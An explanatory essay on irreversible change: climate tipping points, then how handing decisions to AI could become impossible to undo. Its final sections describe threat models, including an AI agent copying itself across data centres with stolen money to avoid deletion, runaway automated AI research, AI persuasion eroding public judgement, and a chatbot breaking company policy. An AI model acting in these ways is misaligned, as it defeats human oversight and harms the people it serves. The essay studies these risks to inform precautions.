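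Random fluctuations can also carry a system over the hill, even if the forcing stays constant. In the cubic model with *F* = 0, chance disturbances would have to move *x* from −1 past 0, a distance of 1. The distance falls to 0.45 at *F* = 0.3 and to about 0.11 at *F* = 0.38. Variable weather could therefore tip a system before the average forcing reaches the threshold, and this becomes more likely as the forcing nears the threshold. In a simple model with a threshold at a forcing of 1, Börner and Dijkstra held the forcing at 0.22 and added random noise. One run tipped and another did not.

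The mechanisms differ in how much warning they give. As a system nears a fold, it recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly. In the cubic model, a small nudge to the lower state dies away about ten times more slowly at *F* = 0.38 than at *F* = 0. Abrams and colleagues note that tipping through speed or chance does not produce this slowing. Real systems often combine the mechanisms, for example when slow warming makes a valley shallower and an unusual year then pushes the system out of it.

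### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system that changes slowly may still be able to return to its old state after warming passes its threshold. In a 2021 paper, Ritchie and colleagues compare two imaginary parts of the climate, one fast and one slow, that both have a threshold of 2 °C of warming. The temperature rises steadily and passes 2 °C in year 50. The fast one tips almost at once, while the slow one starts to tip only after warming has passed 2.5 °C and finishes around year 100.

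If warming turned round during that delay, the slow system might recover. Climate scientists call a temporary crossing of this kind an overshoot. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large and how long an overshoot can be. In its simplest form their rule applies to the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *m*(*t*) + *x*²

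which is a close-up of a fold. The forcing *m* changes over time, and the threshold lies at *m* = 0. When *m* is −0.04, for example, there is a stable state at −0.2 and a hilltop at +0.2. When *m* is above zero, neither exists and *x* can only rise. Suppose that *m* climbs to a peak *R* above the threshold and comes down again, following a parabola like the path of a thrown ball, and that it spends a time *t* above zero. The system escapes tipping if

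*R* × *t*² < 4

If the overshoot peaks at 0.01, *t*² must stay below 400, so the overshoot can last up to 20 units of time. If it peaks at 0.04, *t*² must stay below 100, so the limit is 10 units. Quadrupling the peak halves the time allowed. An overshoot lasting 18 units is safe at the lower peak, where the peak times *t*² is 3.24, but causes tipping at the higher one, where it is 12.96.

In the borderline case, with a peak of 0.04 and a duration of 10, *x* rises at a constant speed of 0.04, from −0.2 when the forcing crosses the threshold to +0.2 when it drops back. At the start and the end *m* is zero, and *x*² supplies the whole speed, since 0.2² = 0.04. Halfway through, *x* is zero and *m* supplies it all. When the forcing drops back to the threshold, the hilltop reappears at zero, behind *x*. As the forcing keeps falling, the hilltop follows *x* upwards and closes the gap without reaching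 it. If the overshoot were slightly shorter or lower, the hilltop would overtake *x*, which would then fall back to the stable state, and if it were slightly longer or higher, *x* would run away.

The square in the rule comes from two effects. Near its old resting point, the system moves at a speed of roughly *R*, and it has to cross a stretch about √*R* wide before its own feedback takes over. When the peak is four times as high, the stretch is twice as wide but the system moves four times as fast, so it crosses in half the time.

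Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Land heats up faster than the sea in summer, which draws moist wind inland. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the share of sunlight the region reflects stays above about 0.53; the present value is about 0.47. If the share peaks at 0.005 above the threshold, it can stay above the threshold for about 30 years without a shutdown. If it peaks at 0.02 above, the limit is about 15 years. Quadrupling the peak excess halves the time limit, as the rule predicts. Ritchie and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, not as guidance for policy.

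The time allowed also depends on how quickly the system reacts. The 2021 paper measures this by the system's recovery time, which is how long it takes to recover from a small disturbance at the level where warming finally settles. If warming peaks above the threshold by a quarter of the distance between the threshold and that final level, the rule allows an overshoot lasting eight times the recovery time. This is 80 years for a system that recovers in ten years, and 800 for one that needs a century.

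Ritchie and colleagues illustrate the point with the simplified Atlantic model, assuming a threshold of 4 °C. In one run, warming exceeds the threshold by 1 °C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The circulation falls from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and stays there. In the other, warming exceeds the threshold by 2 °C but settles at 1.5 °C within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakens sharply and then recovers. The circulation begins to recover only after warming has fallen well below 4 °C, so returning to the threshold would not have been enough.

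For a slow system, the point of no return comes after the threshold. How long after depends on how fast the system responds, how quickly warming can fall, and the level at which warming settles. Even knowing the exact threshold is not enough to date the point of no return, because the date depends partly on what people can do later, including how fast future technology could cool the planet.

The rule holds only for small overshoots and slow, roughly parabolic forcing. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) examined larger overshoots in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*. In their simplest case, the forcing starts one unit below the threshold, jumps above it, stays there and then jumps back. The system can withstand a forcing 0.2 units above the threshold for about 5.1 units of time without tipping, but one 5 units above for only 0.38. Extending the pattern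 for small overshoots to the larger one would give 1.4, nearly four times the actual limit. When the forcing is this strong, the system moves at a roughly constant speed from the old state to the hilltop. That distance is fixed, so doubling the overshoot roughly doubles the speed and halves the time allowed.

When Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber added random noise to the equations, they found a probability of tipping instead of a sharp boundary, and that probability is above zero even if the forcing never reaches the threshold. The 2021 calculations also treat each part of the climate separately, mostly with models that respond on a single timescale. Ritchie and colleagues warn that the overall threshold could be lower if one part can tip another, and nobody had yet calculated safe overshoots for parts that affect each other.

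## Which climate changes cannot be undone, and how well this is known

The thresholds in the previous section followed from equations, but for real parts of the climate, researchers first have to find out whether a threshold exists. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) did this for every part of the climate proposed as a candidate, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. They used traces of past climates, observations and model runs, and judged how much confidence each estimate deserved. To count as a tipping point, a change had to sustain itself beyond some level of warming, but it could be slow.

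The table gives their figures, with warming measured from the pre-industrial level. They have high confidence in the thresholds for the ice sheets and reefs, and low confidence in those for the Amazon and the Atlantic.

| Part of the climate | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3 °C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1–3 °C | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
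| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1–2 °C | About 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2–6 °C | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C | 1.4–8 °C | 50 years (15–300) |
| Arctic summer sea ice | None | – | Keeps pace with warming |

Every loss in the table is irreversible at present, in the sense that no actor is both able and willing to undo it, because nobody can yet cool the planet. The losses differ in what would happen if the planet cooled.

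### Sea ice, reefs and rainforest

Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect an occasional ice-free September above 1.5 °C of warming, frequent ones above 2 °C and one every year at about 3 °C. Summer ice has no threshold, so its area follows the temperature and should largely recover as the temperature falls, which makes it the most reversible of these cases. Winter ice may behave differently, since in some models it disappears abruptly once warming passes about 4.5 °C.

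Corals live with algae that supply much of their food. When the water is too warm, they expel the algae and turn white, and many then die. Each reef has its own threshold, and no single feedback connects reefs across the oceans. Armstrong McKay and colleagues still count reefs as a tipping element (a part of the climate system that can tip) because a marine heatwave can push reefs across a thousand kilometres over their thresholds at the same time.

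*Case Studies*, part of the 2025 Global Tipping Points report, lowers the central estimate of the tipping point for warm-water reefs to 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. The world has already passed 1.2 °C. Between 2023 and 2025, a global bleaching event exposed more than 80% of these reefs to damaging heat. The report gives reefs a greater than 99% chance of tipping even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C. That percentage depends on the estimated range being right, because 1.5 °C is the top of the range.

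Global Tipping Points recommends bringing warming back below 1.2 °C quickly, and eventually to 1 °C, to keep functioning reefs on a meaningful scale. Reefs respond to warming within about a decade, so they can withstand an overshoot for far less time than an ice sheet can. A damaged reef can grow back if enough coral survives nearby, so its loss is irreversible mainly in the sense that recovery is slow. The extinction of any species that dies out with the reefs is permanent.

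On average, about a third of the Amazon basin's rain is water that the forest's trees have returned to the air. Where trees disappear, the land downwind gets less rain, and fires spread more easily. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report an estimate that about 40% of the forest is in places where the present climate could support either rainforest or a degraded, savanna-like landscape. If such an area lost its trees, dryness and fire could keep them from returning even after the climate had cooled to its earlier state, which would be an example of hysteresis. The rest of the forest would be more likely to regrow if it were lost.

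Global Tipping Points now puts large-scale degradation of the Amazon rainforest at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, far below the 2022 estimate of 3.5 °C. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one leaves out deforestation while the later one covers climate and land use together. People have cleared about 17% of the forest since the 1970s. Older work put the threshold for deforestation alone at about 40%, but in combination with warming it might be only 20 to 25%. Climate models do little to settle the threshold for warming. Most recent ones produce no dieback from warming, two older ones produce it at 2.5 and 6.2 °C, and models of that generation underestimate how many trees are dying today.

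### The Greenland ice sheet

Greenland's ice sheet can survive in a climate too warm for it to form, because the top of the ice sheet is high and cold while bare land is low and warm. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that ice spreads over the whole island only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Between that level and the threshold for loss, whether Greenland has a full ice sheet depends on whether it already had one.

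In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) used two independent computer models to test what happens to the ice if warming rises too high and then falls. In each run, the climate warmed from 2000 to 2100, with the highest peaks above 6 °C, then cooled over the following century to a chosen level and stayed there for 100,000 years. The ice sheet's threshold was 2.3 °C in one model and 1.7 °C in the other.

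Peak warming made almost no difference to the ice sheet's final state, because a century of extra heat is short compared with the thousands of years the ice takes to melt. If warming was back at 1.5 °C or less by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models, and its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below one metre. If warming settled above the threshold, the ice disappeared however low the peak had been.

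Bochow and colleagues then slowed the cooling so that it took between 100 and 10,000 years, and had it end at various temperatures. In the runs that ended at 0.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, when the cooling took up to about 500 years, the seas rose by around half a metre before the ice began to recover. When it took 1,000 years, they rose by less than 1.25 metres, and when it took 10,000 years, all the ice could melt, raising the seas by about seven metres, before it grew back. By the end of all these runs, the ice sheet was close to its present size.

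In the simulations, the loss of Greenland's ice is not permanent if the climate cools far enough, but sea level would take many thousands of years to fall. The loss is therefore irreversible under the IPCC's definition for any period that matters to human planning. Whether it also shows hysteresis is less certain, because the two models disagree. In one, lost ice did not fully regrow if warming settled within about half a degree below the threshold. In the other, the ice always returned to the size it would have had without the overshoot. Part of the reason may be that the ground rises once the weight of the ice is gone, which lifts the ice surface into colder air. Both models include this effect, but it seems to be stronger in the second.

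It is also uncertain how fast the Greenland ice sheet would melt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, used a model of the whole climate that includes the ice sheet. They simulated warming that peaked at 6 °C and then returned to pre-industrial temperatures, all within about six centuries. By the end, the ice sheet had lost enough ice to raise the seas by about 3.5 metres. When Bochow and colleagues simulated cooling from similar peaks to 0.5 °C over 1,000 years, the ice sheet lost about a third as much, although the climate stayed warm for longer. Guo and colleagues note that their model simulates somewhat more ice loss than satellites have measured, so it may exaggerate future loss too.

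*Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025) cites a study in which each decade of overshoot above 1.5 °C adds about four centimetres to the median sea-level rise by 2300. The review also reports arguments that the thresholds for parts of Greenland and West Antarctica lie below 1.5 °C and may be close.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. The ice flows out to sea and begins to float at the grounding line. When warm water melts the ice from below, the grounding line moves inland to deeper rock, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the grounding line retreats further. The retreat can stop where the rock slopes upwards again, or where a floating ice shelf holds back the ice behind it.

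Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020), in *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, tested for hysteresis by warming the climate until almost no ice was left, then cooling it again. To keep the ice close to equilibrium, they changed the temperature by only 1 °C every 10,000 years in both directions. They also stopped at each full degree and held the temperature fixed until the ice no longer changed.

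In simulations, much of the marine part of West Antarctica collapsed at around 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, eventually raising the seas by more than two metres. Between 6 and 9 °C, Antarctica lost over 70% of its ice, equivalent to more than 40 metres of sea level. Above 10 °C, it was almost ice-free. When the climate cooled again, the grounding lines in West Antarctica did not return to their present positions until the world was at least 1 °C colder than before industrialisation.

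The pauses make it possible to separate hysteresis from lag. In the runs where temperature changed slowly, the shrinking ice sheet at 6 °C held enough extra ice, compared with the regrowing one, to raise sea level by over 35 metres. Once the ice had time to settle, the gap shrank to a little over 20 metres. Lag therefore accounted for a large part of the original gap, even at 1 °C in 10,000 years, but more than half of it remained.

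Whether the loss is reversible also depends on what one measures. At pre-industrial temperatures, the ice sheet eventually regained nearly all of its volume, so its effect on sea level was almost reversible. But the ice lay in different places, and the West Antarctic ice sheet did not return to its present form. In this model, restoring that form would require a planet colder than it was in 1850.

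Garbe and colleagues found that the exact threshold for West Antarctica shifts with the model's resolution and settings. Their model leaves out the collapse of tall ice cliffs, a disputed process that might speed up the loss. It also takes ocean and air temperatures as given, so the melting ice cannot change them. Their runs show the state the ice would eventually reach if the temperature stayed constant, not the sea level in any particular year.

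Later work with the same model, *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues, 2026), divides Antarctica into 18 drainage basins, each a region whose ice flows out to the same stretch of coast. It found that some basins lose ice steadily as the world warms, while others lose most of theirs at a threshold. The basin containing the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers has one of the lowest thresholds. At 1 °C of warming, it eventually loses about 70% of its ice, equivalent to 0.9 metres of sea level. At 1 to 2 °C, the long-term loss reaches about 40% of the marine ice in West Antarctica.

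Warming has already passed 1 °C, so some of this loss may happen even without further warming, though it could take centuries to become obvious. Winkelmann and colleagues started their simulations from an ice sheet in balance with the pre-industrial climate, but the real ice sheet may not have been in balance. Their results and those of Garbe and colleagues come from the same model, so they are not independent. Other evidence gives the estimate some support. *Sequence of abrupt transitions in Antarctic drainage basins* (2025) found distinct thresholds for West Antarctica's marine basins in all six model set-ups it tried, and satellites have measured Antarctica's greatest ice losses around Thwaites and Pine Island.

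### Warning signs and the Atlantic circulation

The threshold of the Atlantic overturning circulation is the least certain. The 2022 range runs from 1.4 °C, about the present level of warming, to 8 °C. In the climate models behind this range, the circulation collapsed in some runs of one model at 1.4 to 1.9 °C and in another at 2.2 to 2.5 °C, and it weakened gradually in the rest. These models tend to make the circulation too stable, and most of them leave out meltwater from Greenland. The IPCC considers a collapse during this century unlikely, with medium confidence. The 2025 Global Tipping Points report could not rule out that the circulation has already passed its tipping point.

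Some researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the behaviour of the circulation itself. As a system nears a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its swings should become larger and each year should resemble the previous one more. Suppose that each year a system keeps a fraction *a* of last year's disturbance and the weather adds a new random push. The correlation between one year and the next is then *a*, and the variance, which measures the size of the swings, is 1/(1 − *a*²) times that of the pushes. If half of each disturbance survives the year, the variance is 1.3 times that of the pushes. If nine tenths survives, it is 5.3 times.

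With stronger assumptions, the same idea gives a date for reaching the threshold. In the close-up equation for a fold, d*x*/d*t* = *m* + *x*², a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 2√(−*m*). The square of that rate, −4*m*, falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold if the forcing rises steadily. Suppose a record shows a recovery rate of 0.4 in 1950 and 0.2 in 2010. The square has fallen from 0.16 to 0.04 in 60 years, so it will reach zero in 2030. If the true rate in 2010 was 0.25, the same calculation gives 2048.

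Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied this kind of reasoning to the real ocean. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in the early 2000s, so they used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in. A weaker circulation brings less heat there. The temperature swings had grown larger and more persistent. Assuming that the circulation was approaching a fold and that the forcing would rise steadily, they estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

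The date depends on those assumptions. The calculation assumes there is a fold, without testing for one, and works out when the system will reach it. Recovery can slow for other reasons: a longer response time produces exactly the same signs in the linear equation with inertia, which has no threshold. The swings can also grow because the weather has become more variable, with no change in recovery. Early ship measurements were sparse, and a change in how people measured the sea could look like a change in the sea itself. Guo and colleagues describe both the warning signals and the stand-in records as contested, and the IPCC has low confidence in any estimate of how the circulation has changed over the past century.

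Warning signs can also be absent when the danger is real. Tipping through speed or chance produces no slowing, as the previous section explained. Observations covering 150 years can't show much about whether an ice sheet is recovering more slowly, because a single recovery takes thousands of years. Averaging over a large region can hide a threshold in one part of it. Winkelmann and colleagues note that a signal from the whole Antarctic ice sheet might miss the basins nearest to tipping.

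The other way to test this is to run a full climate model and see whether the circulation recovers. In a comparison of models that added large amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic, the circulation recovered in some models but not others once the water stopped. Several later studies simulated warming that overshot and then fell. The circulation generally recovered, but in most of these studies it had not weakened enough to count as collapsed.

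Guo and colleagues modelled greater warming. In their simulations, people emit carbon dioxide at a constant rate until the world is up to 10 °C warmer, then stop, and later remove it at the same rate. The circulation weakened almost in step with the warming, from 17 million cubic metres per second to 6 million at 7 °C and about 3 million at 10 °C. By some definitions it had collapsed. It strengthened again as soon as the climate began to cool, and after high peaks in warming it became stronger than it had been at the start. Its fluctuations shrank as it weakened, whereas they should grow as the circulation approaches a fold if the disturbances from the weather stay the same.

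This contradicts a 2025 warning by Drijfhout and colleagues, who studied climate projections that run well past 2100 and concluded that the circulation heads for a shutdown once it falls below 10 million cubic metres per second. They also treated the end of deep winter mixing, in which cold surface water sinks, as a tipping point. In the runs by Guo and colleagues, the circulation fell below that threshold at about 4 °C of warming, but it held steady when warming stopped there and recovered fully when the climate cooled. Deep mixing nearly stopped south of Greenland, but it continued in the Nordic Seas, began in new places in the Arctic, and later returned to its old sites. In most of the projections that Drijfhout and colleagues used, the climate never cooled, so those projections could not show whether the weakening would last.

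The new result comes from a single model, whose predecessor was among those in which the circulation recovered when researchers added fresh water. Greenland's meltwater also reached only about half the flow that permanently stopped the circulation in some other models. The runs warmed by 1 °C in 50 years, 200 times faster than the Antarctic experiment, and paused for at most 300 years, which may be too short for a slow instability to develop. The circulation can recover from centuries of warming in this model, but the runs cannot rule out a second stable state that it would reach after a longer time.

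Guo and colleagues also assumed that people could remove carbon dioxide as fast as they now emit it, which is far beyond any realistic plan. The circulation still recovered after peaks of 2 and 4 °C when they halved the rate of removal. If they are right, the weakening involves no hysteresis, but the recovery would still take as long as the cooling, which means centuries from the higher peaks. According to Global Tipping Points, Europe would have harsher winters and West Africa a disrupted monsoon if the circulation tipped. These effects could last just as long even after a weakening that is reversible in principle.

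## How handing decisions to AI could become impossible to undo

Researchers can warm a simulated ice sheet, cool it again and see whether the ice grows back, but nobody can run that experiment on a society that has handed its decisions to AI. People who think this handover could be irreversible therefore have to identify what would stop a society from taking the decisions back and explain why those obstacles would last. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest such account, in six claims.

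### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. In their view, people keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought. They think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

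A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and rulers who mistreat the population risk mutiny by soldiers drawn from it. Harmful ideologies need living followers, so the most destructive ones have tended to die out when the communities that adopted them failed.

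The other four claims concern what happens if AI takes over the labour and thought. Both kinds of influence would weaken, because a strike achieves little when machines do the work, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive. Markets and states already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. If all the systems drift together away from human interests, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

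Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of this outcome. In the mild version, people stay rich, perhaps on dividends or state payments, while most economic activity has less and less to do with what they want. In the severe version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can no longer afford necessities.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that societies serve people because they need them, which history only partly supports. The rulers of some oil-exporting countries, which political scientists call rentier states, live on oil revenue instead of taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it has also kept taxing its citizens. Plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on enslaved workers and still abused them. Being needed protects people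 only if they can withhold what they provide. AI would therefore remove one protection among several, and the outcome would depend on how well laws, habits and organised citizens could protect people without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence, an assumption that could fail if people resisted.

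*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People who have delegated a great deal to AI may still have the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and run institutions that can change the arrangement. At least six mechanisms could take these away.

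### Lost skill and entangled infrastructure

An organisation that wants to take work back from AI needs people who can do it. Individuals lose skills they stop practising, but the slower and more serious loss comes when nobody new learns them. One cause is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", as when young people in the retail example stopped training as buyers. This can begin long before AI can do the work, and the fewer people have the skill, the more necessary AI becomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that some organisations cut staff on the false assumption that AI can replace them, so a skill can disappear even where AI does the work badly.

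*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same loss inside a future government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. They then lose the ability to deliberate, until they can no longer contest what the AI decides and their disempowerment becomes irreversible. This conclusion is too strong, because officials who have lost a skill can learn it again if teachers, records or foreign colleagues remain. The loss is therefore usually irreversible in the same senses as the closure of a nuclear industry, through slow recovery and commitment. It becomes absolute only if unwritten knowledge is lost when the last experts die. To be able to take decisions back, an organisation would have to train more people than it needs from day to day and give them real cases to handle without AI. This costs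 money every year and may never bring a visible benefit.

Even skilled people may be unable to take work back from AI if it has grown beyond what they can do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "irreversible entanglement". In their account, AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, then run departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, only more AI can keep up with it. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking their collapse. They compare this to the power grid, which people cannot shut off without immense harm.

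Suppose a port's planners could once schedule 200 containers an hour, its AI schedules 2,000, and the surrounding region has come to rely on the larger flow. The port could switch off the AI at any time, but even if it rehired every former planner, it could handle only a tenth of the traffic. Nobody responsible for feeding the region would accept that loss of supplies, so the handover is irreversible in the sense that no actor is both able and willing to undo it. It may also involve hysteresis, because the region would still need the larger flow even if the savings that first justified the AI disappeared.

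However, the power grid also shows that people can change how a service runs while depending on it. Modern societies cannot do without electricity, yet engineers repair the grid, replace its power stations and change its fuel while it runs. Entanglement with AI therefore amounts to a loss of control only if people also can't replace or redirect the AI. The port keeps a way back if it can switch to another supplier's system, can run at reduced volume for a while, and rehearses both.

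Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Markets had adopted automated trading over years. That day, a single large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading algorithms wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. Prices rebounded within half an hour, but markets have continued to rely on automated trading, although regulators and exchanges have still been able to change the rules under which the algorithms trade.

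### Competitors and governments

Even an organisation that has kept its skills may be unable to afford to use them. Suppose several haulage firms each earn 3 on every 100 of sales, after spending 4 on having people review their decisions. If all but one drop the review and cut their prices from 100 to 96, they still earn 3. The firm that keeps its reviewers has costs of 97, so it loses 1 on every sale. If all the firms kept their reviewers, the price would stay at 100 and each would earn 3.

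Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about armed forces, which would become weaker than their rivals if they withdrew. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that the pressure could begin well before AI works alone, because people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their output reflects human values less faithfully, keeping a person involved does not solve the problem.

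Here, too, no single actor is both able and willing to go back, although all of them together could. This can happen even if nothing has been destroyed. If the haulage firms agreed tomorrow to restore human review, the competitive pressure to do without it would disappear. Firms that still had reviewers could resume at once, while the others would first have to train new ones. Competition therefore prevents a return only while it lasts. But if it lasts long enough for firms to lose the skills they need for review, the delegation continues after the competition ends, an effect called hysteresis.

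The obvious remedy is a rule that binds every competitor, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least say. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rival states would honour a voluntary halt to AI development that nobody could verify. AI companies have sometimes paused work on their own, but a company that pauses alone still faces the same competitive pressure.

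Governments could enforce such rules, but they might no longer need to listen to the people who want those rules. Kulveit and colleagues write that states depend on citizens for tax revenue, to serve as soldiers and police, and to make and apply the law. AI companies could provide the revenue, surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace much of the security force, and AI could draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Elections might continue while the government had less and less reason to respect what voters wanted.

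Handing decisions to AI could leave no one both able and willing to undo it, as in a long-lived dictatorship. Such regimes can fall when the police refuse to shoot at protesters, but obedient AI systems would not refuse, and they might identify the organisers before a protest began. Rulers who kept control of the AI could still change course. In that case, most people would have lost their power to a small group, rather than humanity losing it to machines. Kulveit and colleagues think people should worry about both outcomes.

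Some remedies would weaken citizens further. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from the proceeds, people have an income but rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. More promising safeguards include human officers with a right to refuse orders, and constitutional guarantees that courts can enforce. Citizens would have to secure these while the state still needed their taxes and service, because afterwards they would have little to bargain with.

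### Damaged judgement and copies out of reach

Every remedy discussed so far requires people to notice the problem and agree to act. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could also damage people's ability to do either. AI systems could test and refine persuasive messages far faster than people learn to distrust them. Many people might come to understand the world mainly through AI-written news and advice from AI companions. An extreme ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could also survive after ruining its human followers.

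Here again, no actor is both able and willing to take decisions back from AI. People have the power to do so, and perhaps the skill, but too few want to. This is also the hardest case to judge, because people may simply have changed their minds, just as hardly anyone today wants to memorise long poems instead of reading them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want. A useful test is whether people would still be content if they had accurate information and could see others living differently. Schools, news organisations and communities that do without AI would help to keep that comparison possible. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create.

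The last mechanism is closest to the familiar story of machines seizing control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that somebody releases a capable AI agent (a system that acts on its own) without safeguards. It copies itself to many data centres and pays for them with stolen money, much as North Korea has raised billions through hacking. Deleting one copy would not stop the agent while others remained. They concede that ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody told to cause harm, accomplished nothing. They also consider fully automated AI research, in which thousands of copies of an AI design its successors faster than people can check them. They warn that if people lost control of this process, they could not return to a safer arrangement.

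Published model weights cannot be recalled either, but they do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas these systems might avoid deletion. Nobody would be able to reverse the situation, however many people wanted to, so precautions have to be in place beforehand. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends controlling where people deploy a system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. For instance, a system that manages a warehouse should not be able to make bank transfers unless its task requires them.

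Gradual delegation can create the conditions for a sudden loss of control. Every useful task that people hand over to AI comes with some access, and the total grows even if each grant is reasonable. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. Stix and colleagues argue that the danger would remain even if the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals were solved, because ordinary malfunctions could still occur. Society would have to keep such a system in check indefinitely or take back some of its access, which the other mechanisms could by then have made very difficult.

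### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters is the one after which people trying to reduce the risk can no longer make a significant difference. He calls this the point of no return and gives three examples of how it might arrive unnoticed.

In one example, a company has built an AI agent with superhuman abilities and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon finish and release their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. An AI takeover might take years, but nobody can now prevent it. In another, many limited AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. People wish they had done more research or built a political movement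 earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In a third, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

A newspaper reader would see no loss of control in any of these cases, because the confined agent obeys, the economy is growing and the persuasive AI can do little except persuade. As in Russell's account of the earlier transition, the time to act runs out before the harm arrives, which in discussions of irreversibility is called commitment. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says the same of climate change because its effects are so delayed.

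Kokotajlo defines the point of no return relative to particular people working to reduce the risk from AI. A campaigner with no access to governments might reach it years before a head of state does, so there may be no single date for humanity. His examples also depend on forecasts of what other people will do. The rivals in his first example might delay their release after a frightening accident, and the political opposition in the second could collapse after a scandal. An ice sheet's point of no return also depends on later human choices, but physics limits how quickly the ice can respond, and nobody can calculate comparable limits on how quickly public opinion can change.

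He also allows that influence might fade over several years and that the decline may already have begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already ceded their authority. It suggests tracking control over long periods to detect a decline before its worst effects. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include the search for thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

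### What exactly is lost

Most definitions of loss of control concern an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who goes hungry despite a good harvest, because they cannot cook, lacks control in this sense.

They name four requirements for this kind of control. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They must be able to observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of an organisation must also pursue goals that fit the whole. For example, a driver who earns a bonus for scanning parcels may scan them and then keep them.

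Under this definition, people can lose control of an AI system without losing much else. When an Air Canada chatbot promised discounts against company policy, the airline could still fly passengers where they wanted to go. People can also lose control of what matters to them even when every AI system does what its user asks. For example, if litigants flood the courts with false AI-generated evidence, judges may be unable to decide cases reliably.

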